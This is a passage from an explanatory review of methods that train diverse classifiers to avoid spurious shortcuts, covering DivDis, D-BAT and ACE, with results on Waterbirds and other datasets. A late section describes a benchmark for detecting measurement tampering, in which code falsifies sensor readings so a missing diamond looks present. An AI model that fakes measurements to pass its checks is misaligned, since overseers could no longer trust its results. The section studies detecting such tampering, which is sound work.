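The ResNet-50 pretrained with labels may have succeeded because ImageNet's categories include dozens of kinds of bird, so it had already learned to tell birds apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT learned from the same labels and its better DivDis head scored 22.7%, below the 33.1% of ordinary training.

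Changing the architecture without pretraining helped little in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, where five of the ten classes form the intended group. Benoit and colleagues repeated it with a ViT and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every input to every unit in its first layer. Agreement scores were again high (0.85 to 0.90), but accuracy on the intended grouping was only 56.1% to 59.2%.

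### Training more hypotheses

Benoit and colleagues (2023) found that training more hypotheses did not help when they tested the second-best network for each dataset and method. The table gives the accuracy of the best hypothesis in each set, and the last column gives the accuracy achieved with two hypotheses and the best network.

| Dataset, method and network | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best network, 2 hypotheses |
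|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT, ViT with labels | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis, MoCo-v2 | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, ViT with MAE | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis, ResNet-50 with labels | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

D-BAT's best score can't fall because each new network leaves the earlier ones unchanged. On Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth networks scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5% on their own. They differed from the earlier networks but were no better at classifying birds. DivDis trains all its heads together on one backbone, so adding a head can make the others worse. On Office-Home, its best score fell with every added head.

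On Waterbirds, with the ResNet-50 pretrained on labels, the best DivDis head became less accurate as the number of heads grew to 64, even though the argument for covering many hypotheses should have applied most strongly with the most heads.

A preliminary investigation by Benoit and colleagues suggested that training fails to minimise the diversity loss properly with more than about eight heads, because the loss averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads with balanced answers, which have a mutual information of 0.69, add only 0.0003 to the average.

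Adding heads also changes the balance between the label loss and the diversity term. In the common objective given at the start, each head keeps its full label loss, but its pairs make up a smaller share of the diversity term. For a given average similarity, the part of the term that involves any one head is 1/32 as large with 64 heads as with two. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of the average. Copies would then incur a large penalty, but two heads that differ in a meaningless way would still avoid it.

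### One dataset that favours either architecture

The best network also depends on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT by building a task around the inductive biases of two architectures, an MLP and the convolutional network ResNet-18. The intended label again divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They found one unintended labeling that the MLP learns especially easily and another that suits ResNet-18.

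All three labelings agreed on the roughly 12,000 training images. On the roughly 24,000 unlabeled images, the intended labeling disagreed with one unintended labeling on every image and agreed with the second on half of them. The table gives the 2023 accuracy of D-BAT's two-network sets on held-out images from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones.

| Labeling that the intended one always contradicts | MLP | ResNet-18 |
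|---|---:|---:|
| The one the MLP prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In the first row, the first MLP learns its preferred labeling. The second MLP succeeds because contradicting that labeling on every unlabeled image produces exactly the intended one. The first ResNet-18 instead learns a labeling that matches the intended one half the time, so contradicting it on every image is also right half the time. In the second row, the roles of the MLP and ResNet-18 are reversed.

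The effect was weaker with a ViT and ResNet-18. The ViT scored 76.4% with the unlabeled data that suited it and 68.1% with the data that suited ResNet-18, so even with the latter it was well above chance. ResNet-18's corresponding scores were 79.0% and 58.1%.

These experiments show that D-BAT's result can depend on which shortcut the first network takes. They are weaker evidence that the second network learned a concept. In the successful cases, the intended labeling is the reverse of the first network's preferred labeling on every test image, so accuracy would be high whether the second network had learned the class groups or only to reverse the first network's predictions. A better test would use images, absent from both sets, on which the intended labeling matches the preferred labeling but not the other unintended one.

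### Features missing from a frozen encoder

Freezing a backbone limits meaningless differences between classifiers, but it may also remove the intended difference. Pagliardini and colleagues raised this objection in 2022 to gradient methods that use a fixed pretrained encoder (the backbone). If simplicity bias led the encoder to discard a feature, no head on top of it can recover that feature.

Suppose the encoder gives the same features to a duck on a lawn and a sparrow on the same lawn. Every head must then give them the same label. A nonlinear head can use information that a linear head can't, but only if that information is in the features.

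The objection is strongest when the encoder learned from the same biased labels. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that under a complete spurious correlation, a shared extractor trained on the labels first would discard the harder feature, and training the heads later could not recover it. ImageNet contains birds in many settings, so an encoder pretrained on it is much less likely to discard information about the birds.

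Pagliardini and colleagues also compared D-BAT with the 2021 gradient penalty, using images that joined a 0 or 1 to a 7 or 9. They trained two heads, first directly on the pixels and then on a small convolutional encoder. The penalty barely improved the heads' use of the harder digit at settings that kept them accurate on ordinary images. The heads failed even when they had all the pixels, so this result doesn't support the objection about discarded features. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute the failure to the many ways networks can have orthogonal gradients while using the same information, and they acknowledge that more heads might have helped.

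Results on Camelyon17 partly answer the objection. Teney and colleagues trained linear classifiers there on frozen features with diversity penalties, and the best of them usually beat the ordinary classifier at the new hospital. The encoder had therefore kept useful signals that ordinary training of the last layer did not use. A network's features can contain much that its predictions don't reveal, although the result doesn't show that every intended feature survives. The correlation in Camelyon17 is also incomplete, so training an encoder on it would favor keeping several signals more than training on the altered Waterbirds data would.

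One could test an encoder by training a head on labelled images in which the two concepts do not match. If even that head can't learn to recognize the bird, a head trained with a diversity objective on the same frozen features can't either. The test requires the labels that diversity methods try to do without, but a small set might be enough to compare encoders.

Unfreezing a pretrained backbone lets it recover lost features from the pixels. It also lets the model fit arbitrary labelings again and, with gradient penalties, lets the backbone copy one feature into several channels. The choice between freezing and unfreezing depends on whether missing features or meaningless differences between classifiers are the greater risk.

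### Diversity in large networks

Large networks more easily find shortcuts for disagreeing, so Pagliardini and colleagues had to give disagreement a smaller weight with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 than with the much smaller LeNet.

Encouraging diversity can harm ensembles of large networks even when training uses no unlabeled data. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained about 600 ensembles, which average their members' predictions. They added terms to the training loss that encouraged or discouraged differences between those predictions. Encouraging differences improved ensembles of small networks such as ResNet-8, but consistently harmed ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet-18. Discouraging differences was often harmless in large networks and sometimes helped.

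Their analysis splits the loss of an ensemble into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average loss of the members} - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is how much averaging the members' predictions improves on the average member. It is zero when all members make the same prediction. More diversity improves the ensemble only if the members' average loss rises by less than the diversity does.

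Suppose two ensemble members each give the correct class of a hard image a probability of 0.5. If they move to 0.7 and 0.3, their average is still 0.5 and the ensemble's loss stays at 0.69. If both instead start at 0.99, neither can go much higher, so they can differ by 0.4 only if one drops to about 0.59. The average then falls to 0.79 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.24. Abe and colleagues attribute the harm partly to this effect, because large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions.

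These results don't directly contradict DivDis or D-BAT, which encourage differences on unlabeled images and may keep only one hypothesis. But as noted for D-BAT, the same problem arises when the first network already classifies most of the unlabeled images correctly.

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture or form of pretraining, which would create differences without a penalty. Abe and colleagues tested a similar idea by forming more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks. Mixing architectures improved average accuracy slightly, but using more powerful networks improved it much more, even though their predictions were less diverse. These averages don't show whether mixed architectures would more often include the intended concept.

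A larger network can also keep relying on a shortcut for longer. In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds. The test images paired the same backgrounds with the wrong digits. With eight backgrounds per digit, a LeNet with 62,000 parameters scored 71.3%, while networks with 175,000 and 369,000 parameters scored 13.0% and 26.6%. The larger networks had apparently memorised which background belonged to which digit.

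Averaging eight independently trained LeNets, without any diversity objective, raised accuracy to 88.4% and reduced the share of answers that followed the background from 26.9% to 16.3%. Hidayat cautions that individual members may not have relied less on the background, since averaging could have cancelled their errors. The comparison of network sizes used one training recipe and left out runs in which the larger networks failed to fit the training distribution.

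### Diversifying attention heads

The attention heads in a single transformer can already specialise. Unlike the heads discussed so far, which are classifiers, each attention head determines how to combine information from different patches of an image. The network merges the heads' outputs before classifying the image.

Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, applied a gradient penalty to attention heads. They computed the gradient of the network's top score through one head at a time to measure how that head's contribution depended on each patch. The penalty was the squared cosine between these gradients for every pair of heads. They hoped that a transformer's existing biases would steer training away from the single-pixel solutions found with separate networks.

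At test time, they could switch off all but one attention head. They used labelled validation images from outside the training distribution to choose which head to keep, so the results with selection are an upper bound. The table gives their 2023 accuracy on the unaltered Waterbirds data.

| Training | All attention heads | Selected attention head |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 83.9% | 88.0% |

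With all attention heads active, the penalty added only 0.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Selection helped even after ordinary training, which suggests that attention heads specialise to some extent without a diversity objective. With selection, the penalty added 2.3 points.

Tests on the digit-and-vehicle pictures give better evidence of what the attention heads learned. The digit matched the vehicle in 90% of the training images, and each head was then tested on a balanced set to see how well it predicted either one. After ordinary training, many heads predicted both to some degree. With the penalty, most predicted the digit or the vehicle but not both. This difference is meaningful because digits and vehicles are separate objects that people recognise.

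However, the spurious correlation was incomplete in both datasets. The Waterbirds training set included 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds, so training on the labels alone encouraged the network to learn about birds. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also describe the experiments as early. The method compares gradients with respect to numbers that the transformer computes from each patch. If those computations are trainable, they could in principle create the same redundant copies as a shared extractor.

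### Larger datasets and newer features

The pretrained networks in the 2023 comparison were all trained on ImageNet. Newer foundation models are trained on much larger and more varied collections, so their features might let a simple head use more of the intended concepts. CLIP's more human-like use of shape is encouraging, but the strong hospital signals in pathology models are a reason for doubt. There seem to be no comparable tests of DivDis and D-BAT on such features, so it is unclear whether newer pretraining would reduce the large gaps between networks.

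*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) describes another way to scale up the training of diverse ensembles. The method works on ImageNet and needs no separate unlabeled dataset. During training, it identifies images that are hard for the ensemble and encourages the members to disagree on them. The paper reports large benefits on images from new distributions, both when the members' predictions are averaged and when their weights are averaged into one network.

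Using hard training images removes the mark that distinguishes an unlabeled dataset from the training set, so a flip rule cannot use it. But an image can be hard because two concepts conflict, as with a duck on a lawn, or because it is blurred or mislabeled. Classifiers can disagree about a blurred duck without using a second concept. And if bird and background match in every training image, no choice of hard images can separate them. Rubinstein and Scimeca judge the method by accuracy on new distributions and by how well disagreement detects unfamiliar images, and neither measures what the members disagree about.

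## ACE: confident disagreement on selected examples

ACE trains two heads to disagree on only some of the unlabeled images, and to be confident when they do. Daniels and colleagues introduced it in September 2025 for a problem called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from the context where it was defined to a more general one. This is difficult because features that agree in the first context can disagree in the second.

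Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated an earlier version of the idea in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, using photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. An ordinary classifier learned to distinguish them by brightness. Their algorithm produced a second classifier that detected the tanks, and a person could tell the classifiers apart by looking at the two unlabeled images on which they disagreed most. The 2025 paper gives the technical details, which the post omitted.

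### The mix rate and the loss

The mix rate is the share of target inputs on which two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ disagree:

$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\}\right]$$

For two features that always match in training, the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio that Benoit and colleagues use. Let $C_1$ be the background and $C_2$ the bird, with 1 for water or waterbird and 0 for land or landbird. A duck on a lawn belongs to group $(0,1)$ and a sparrow over a lake to group $(1,0)$. The user has to supply a lower bound on the mix rate but doesn't need to know its exact value.

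Both heads fit the labelled images with the usual cross-entropy. For the unlabeled images, Daniels and colleagues use this simplified loss in their proofs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-m^{(0,1)}_x \log\left(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)\right) - m^{(1,0)}_x \log\left(p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\right)\right]$$

Here $p_i(y)$ is the probability that head $i$ assigns to class $y$ on image $x$. The mask $m_x$ is 1 if the method has selected the image for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. With $N$ images and a lower bound $\bar r_g$ for the group, the method selects the $\lfloor N \bar r_g \rfloor$ images most likely to belong to it, according to the heads' predictions.

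Training alternates between two steps. The method first selects images for each group while holding the weights fixed. It then holds the selection fixed, treats the group's two answers as correct labels, and changes the weights to fit them. Labels that a model makes for itself like this are called pseudo-labels. The new predictions determine the next selection. The bound starts at 0 and rises every epoch, so only the most extreme cases get pseudo-labels at first.

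### One step by hand

The table lists six unlabeled images. Its middle columns give the two heads' probabilities of "waterbird", $p_1$ and $p_2$. The probability of group $(0,1)$ is $(1-p_1)\,p_2$, and the probability of group $(1,0)$ is $p_1(1-p_2)$.

| Image | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Group (0,1) | Group (1,0) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: duck on a lake | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: sparrow in a field | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
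| C: duck on a lawn | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
| D: sparrow over a lake | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | **0.48** |
| E: gull in a car park | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| F: robin by a pond | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

If the bound is one sixth for each group, the method selects images C and D, one for each group. The loss on C is $-\ln 0.42 = 0.87$, and it falls if head 1 moves from 0.30 towards 0 and head 2 from 0.60 towards 1. The loss on D is $-\ln 0.48 = 0.73$, and it falls if head 1 moves from 0.80 towards 1 and head 2 from 0.40 towards 0. The other four images contribute nothing to the loss. Both heads initially used a mix of bird and background, and the step makes head 1 rely more on the background and head 2 more on the bird.

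With two images per group, the method would also select E and F and give both the right pseudo-labels, even though head 2 currently misclassifies them. With three per group, F would be in both lists, and each head would receive opposite labels for it. The true mix rate is four in six, so a bound of six disagreements is too high.

The method can find mismatched images early because the heads are unsure about them. If two identical heads both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.5, each of the two ways they can disagree has a probability of 0.25. At 0.95, that falls to about 0.05. A head that uses both the bird and the background gets conflicting evidence from a duck on a lawn, so its probability is close to 0.5 and the image starts near the top of the list. A badly blurred duck on a lake would also start there, even though its bird and background match.

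### What selectivity permits

The first claimed protection is that the heads may agree where the two concepts agree. Daniels and colleagues express this using proper scoring rules, which here means losses that the true pair of concepts can minimise. The diversity term in DivDis is proper only when the concepts are statistically independent, which means a mix rate of 0.5 if each concept splits the images evenly. D-BAT's is proper only at a mix rate of 1. ACE's is proper at any mix rate, provided that neither group's bound exceeds that group's true share.

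The proof treats the target data as one fixed set, but the experiments draw target images in batches of 64. When the mix rate and the bound are both 0.1, the method selects six images from each batch if it applies a single bound to both groups. About 37% of random batches contain fewer than six mismatched images. In those batches, training pushes the heads to disagree on at least one image where bird and background match, even though the bound is correct for the full dataset.

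A proper loss doesn't guarantee a good answer, because its other minima can be "arbitrarily far from the true distribution", as Daniels and colleagues point out. In the earlier DivDis example, head 1 follows the background on 100 target images, 50 of water and 50 of land. A total bound of 0.1, divided evenly between the two groups, selects five images from each. Any second head with definite answers then has a loss of 0 if it contradicts head 1 on at least five water images and five land images. Only about one labeling in 2.2 billion fails this test. At a bound of 0.5, 31% of labelings pass, compared with one in 79 that satisfied DivDis.

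So selectivity removes a reason for heads to become wrong, but by itself it excludes far fewer empty differences than independence does. ACE relies on the second protection to exclude them.

### Confidence and sparse regions

ACE's pseudo-labels are all 0 or 1, so a head that outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every selected image. Self-training methods rely on this kind of penalty to move decision boundaries into regions with few images. Suppose a head's score rises by 5 for each unit of distance from its boundary. An image 0.1 units away gets a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47, while one a full unit away gets 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. The loss is therefore lower when the boundary passes through a sparse region, because fewer images are close to it.

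This argument assumes smoothness, meaning that a head's output can't change abruptly between similar inputs. If the score could rise by 500 per unit, the image 0.1 units away would have almost no loss, and the head's boundary could lie anywhere. The backbone is also trainable in these experiments, so training can create a gap in the features where none existed.

Selecting examples weakens the pressure further. Confident disagreement is usually least likely on the images nearest a boundary, so the method may never select those images or penalize uncertainty about them. At a bound of 0.1, nine tenths of the target images receive no pseudo-label. Raising the bound increases the pressure but risks forcing disagreement where there should be none.

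A boundary in a sparse region is useful only if sparse regions separate human concepts. Daniels and colleagues support this premise with the natural abstraction hypothesis, citing Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth describes a natural abstraction as a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away. "Tree" is an example because it leaves out the exact position of each molecule, which makes no predictable difference to anything distant. A system with limited capacity benefits from such summaries, which would explain why many neural networks have a simple internal representation of trees. Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would also represent human values simply.

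The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which summaries a system will find useful, not directly about gaps between examples. Age is a useful summary of a person, but people's ages vary continuously. The hospital that produced a tissue slide is also a good candidate for a natural abstraction, since it predicts the colours of thousands of other slides. A simple classifier using features from the pathology model Phikon-v2 could identify the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. A confident head might therefore find a cleaner gap between hospitals than between tumours and normal tissue.

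Daniels and colleagues also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge towards one shared representation. Such convergence would make a gap less likely to be a quirk of a single network. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for network width and depth, and most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, though agreement about which examples are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the networks agreed on which examples were neighbours but did not show the same agreement on the distances between them. Two networks could therefore put the same ducks next to each other but place ducks and sparrows at different distances.

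The dispute isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove signs of global convergence, because it adjusts a maximum taken over many layers. But a gap that every network shared could still separate hospitals.

### Six datasets at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets with complete spurious correlations:

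| Dataset | Two concepts that match in training |
|---|---|
| Toy grid | Horizontal and vertical position |
| Digit with clothing | 0 or 1; top or bottom |
| Digit with vehicle | 0 or 1; car or truck |
| Altered Waterbirds | Bird; background |
| Celebrity portraits | Hair colour; gender |
| Sentence pairs | Contradiction; negation words |

The experiments used target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the runs were repeated with three random seeds. Every method trained two classifiers. ACE and DivDis used two heads on a shared ResNet-50 for photographs or a shared BERT language model for text, while D-BAT trained two separate networks. ACE used a bound of 0.1 or 0.5, written ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5.

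In line with the theory, ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was valid and fairly close to the true mix rate, and the other two were sensitive to departures from the mix rates their losses assume. On the three realistic datasets (birds, portraits and sentences), ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy was close to the highest at every mix rate. Raising the bound gradually during training helped ACE 0.5 substantially at low mix rates and ACE 0.1 only a little. The paper graphs these accuracies but gives no table of exact values.

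Appendix F reports accuracy on both concepts, which is a better test than accuracy on the intended one alone. If one head classifies birds and the other classifies backgrounds, the difference between them is meaningful. On Waterbirds and the portraits, DivDis was less accurate on the unintended concept than the intended one, even though ordinary training favors the unintended one. Blending could explain this, since a head that should have learned only the background may also have used the bird.

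Class imbalance complicates the comparison. At a mix rate of 0.5, one of the two mismatched groups makes up 49% of the portraits and the other only 1%. Dividing ACE 0.1's bound evenly would require 5% from each group and create false disagreements in the smaller one. Daniels and colleagues therefore used a combined bound for the realistic datasets and separate bounds for the three simpler ones. Swapping the two arrangements worsened performance on both kinds of data. Imbalance also changes the mix rate that suits DivDis. On the portraits, hair colour and gender are independent at a mix rate of about 0.75.

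The design of the toy grid favours ACE's premise. Lee and colleagues spread their unlabeled points evenly over a square, which leaves no sparse region to find. Daniels and colleagues instead put a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so that the data would look more like two-valued features separated by gaps. The square is two units wide, so neighbouring clusters are 100 standard deviations apart. Success on this grid shows that ACE can use a gap, but not that natural images contain one in the right place.

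### Waterbirds with some mismatched training images

The 2025 paper gives exact figures for the unaltered Waterbirds data. Both classifiers learned from the bird labels, without background labels. The scores depend on oracle test data.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
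| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The background score is the best evidence that ACE can produce a meaningful difference. Half of the test birds have the wrong background, so a perfect bird classifier and a head that split the images by irrelevant noise would both score about 50% on backgrounds. With ACE 0.5, one head identified the background in 90.7% of images, while another identified the bird in 92.8%. Few rules that blend bird and background, or that rely on noise, could produce both scores.

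ACE 0.5's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is less certain, because the DivDis score varied by 8.1 points between runs. Lee and colleagues also reported 81.0% for DivDis on the same task in 2022, after tuning on average accuracy. Daniels and colleagues tuned on validation loss, which suits ACE better, so their comparison reflects how settings were chosen as well as how the models were trained.

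ACE 0.1 did barely better on the worst group than ordinary training. Its bound was valid but far below the test set's mix rate of about 0.5, so it put little pressure on the classifiers to disagree.

When the researchers did supply background labels for the second concept, ACE 0.5 reached 94.8% on backgrounds and 75.6% on the worst group, and D-BAT's average bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. A likely reason for this rise is that D-BAT's first network had learned a cleaner background concept, which conflicted more clearly with the bird.

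### Choosing the bound without labels

A user with unlabeled photographs doesn't know how many contain a mismatch. Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with many different bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't raise the validation loss much. Once the bound exceeds the true mix rate, the method has to label matching images as mismatches, so the loss should jump. The signal was very strong on the simple image datasets and moderately strong on birds and portraits. But the researchers chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rates and test scores, and they call it ad hoc.

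Validation loss on labelled and unlabelled images together also tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly, while loss on the labelled images alone correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction. In these datasets, the second concept is the most obvious clean way to divide the target images besides the shortcut, so a low loss usually means that a head has found it. With a different clean division, the same procedure could fail without the user noticing. For example, if a stripe of sensor noise appeared on 30% of the target images and a head used it to reverse its answers, the loss could stay low for bounds up to 0.3, and the user would then mistake 0.3 for the rate at which two concepts conflict.

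### Measurement tampering

The last experiment concerns measurement tampering detection, the task of distinguishing good outcomes from ones that someone has only made look good on the measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) includes a dataset of short programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, a robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other code falsifies the shine and the description. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone.

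In the trusted examples, the measurements are always accurate, so "the diamond is there" and "the measurements are positive" are completely correlated. About 10% of the untrusted examples are false positives, where the measurements are positive but the diamond is missing. Daniels and colleagues relied on knowledge of the task when they set the bound to 0.1 and used only one disagreement group. They used one group because nobody in this dataset tampers when the diamond is there.

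They tested small language models on the diamond programs and on a set of generated stories, with eight seeds each. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a real positive above a fake one. The best existing method, which detects measurements that contradict each other, scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE scored below that method but well above the simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines, but scored below ACE on both datasets.

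ACE treated the untrusted examples as unlabeled, so it might still work against someone who never leaves a failed attempt to tamper. But the benchmark's detectors build on a network already trained to predict the measurements. If that training included untrusted examples, as the benchmark's design suggests, ACE's starting features depended on those examples' measurements.

This experiment comes closest to testing dataset recognition. All the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones, and Daniels and colleagues warn that this might make the heads disagree consistently even where the concepts agree. But a head that only recognised hard examples couldn't separate real from fake positives within the untrusted set, so it would score about 0.5. ACE must have found something closer to the intended distinction, at least for the diamonds.

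### Starting from noise or a dataset cue

ACE amplifies whatever difference its selection finds first. In the six-image example, suppose head 2 is a copy of head 1, except that it responds to a stripe of sensor noise on images A and B. Head 2 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.60 on the duck on the lake and 0.40 on the sparrow in the field, while head 1 still gives 0.95 and 0.05.

The sparrow in the field now has the highest chance of being in group $(0,1)$, at $0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.38$. The duck on the lake has the highest chance of being in group $(1,0)$, also 0.38. No other image scores above 0.21. The method selects these two images and trains head 2 to call the sparrow a waterbird and the duck a landbird. If no training image has the stripe, the labels don't prevent these predictions, and further steps strengthen them.

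Heads can easily start with such a difference. Suppose both heads are linear, with frozen features as inputs, and one feature is 0 throughout the training data. The labelled images then give no gradient for the weight on that feature, so apart from any weight decay, each head keeps its random starting value. Training on labels makes the heads use the other features more similarly, but they still differ on this one.

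If a mark appears on every target image and the target data are balanced, D-BAT prefers the flip rule to the bird classifier. Both can reach a loss of 0 in ACE, so selecting examples removes the preference but leaves a tie. Sparse regions don't break the tie in favour of the bird classifier, because two cameras with clearly different contrast produce two clusters of images with a gap between them. Continuously varying random noise is less of a threat because it leaves no such gap.

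Daniels and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that hypotheses that fit the labelled data may still disagree because of unrelated features. They suggest penalising the distance between the features of labelled and target images. That would make it harder for the hypotheses to use a camera's contrast, but it could also damage the intended distinction, because some of the distance comes from the mismatched combinations that ACE needs.

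None of the experiments measures how often this happens. All six datasets, the unaltered Waterbirds data and the tampering tasks contain a known second human concept. So does CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Kahn (2023) reports in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that an agent trained with ACE collected a moved coin 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the previous best software. The 2025 paper doesn't test a task such as Camelyon17, where hospitals differ visibly and "tumour" may have only one sensible reading, so it leaves open whether ACE's heads would agree there or one would confidently detect the hospital instead.

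Two of the paper's authors, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, have a commercial interest in ACE. Kahn identifies them as cofounders of Aligned AI, which partly funded the research. Gorman told him in 2023 that a patent for the method was pending. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.
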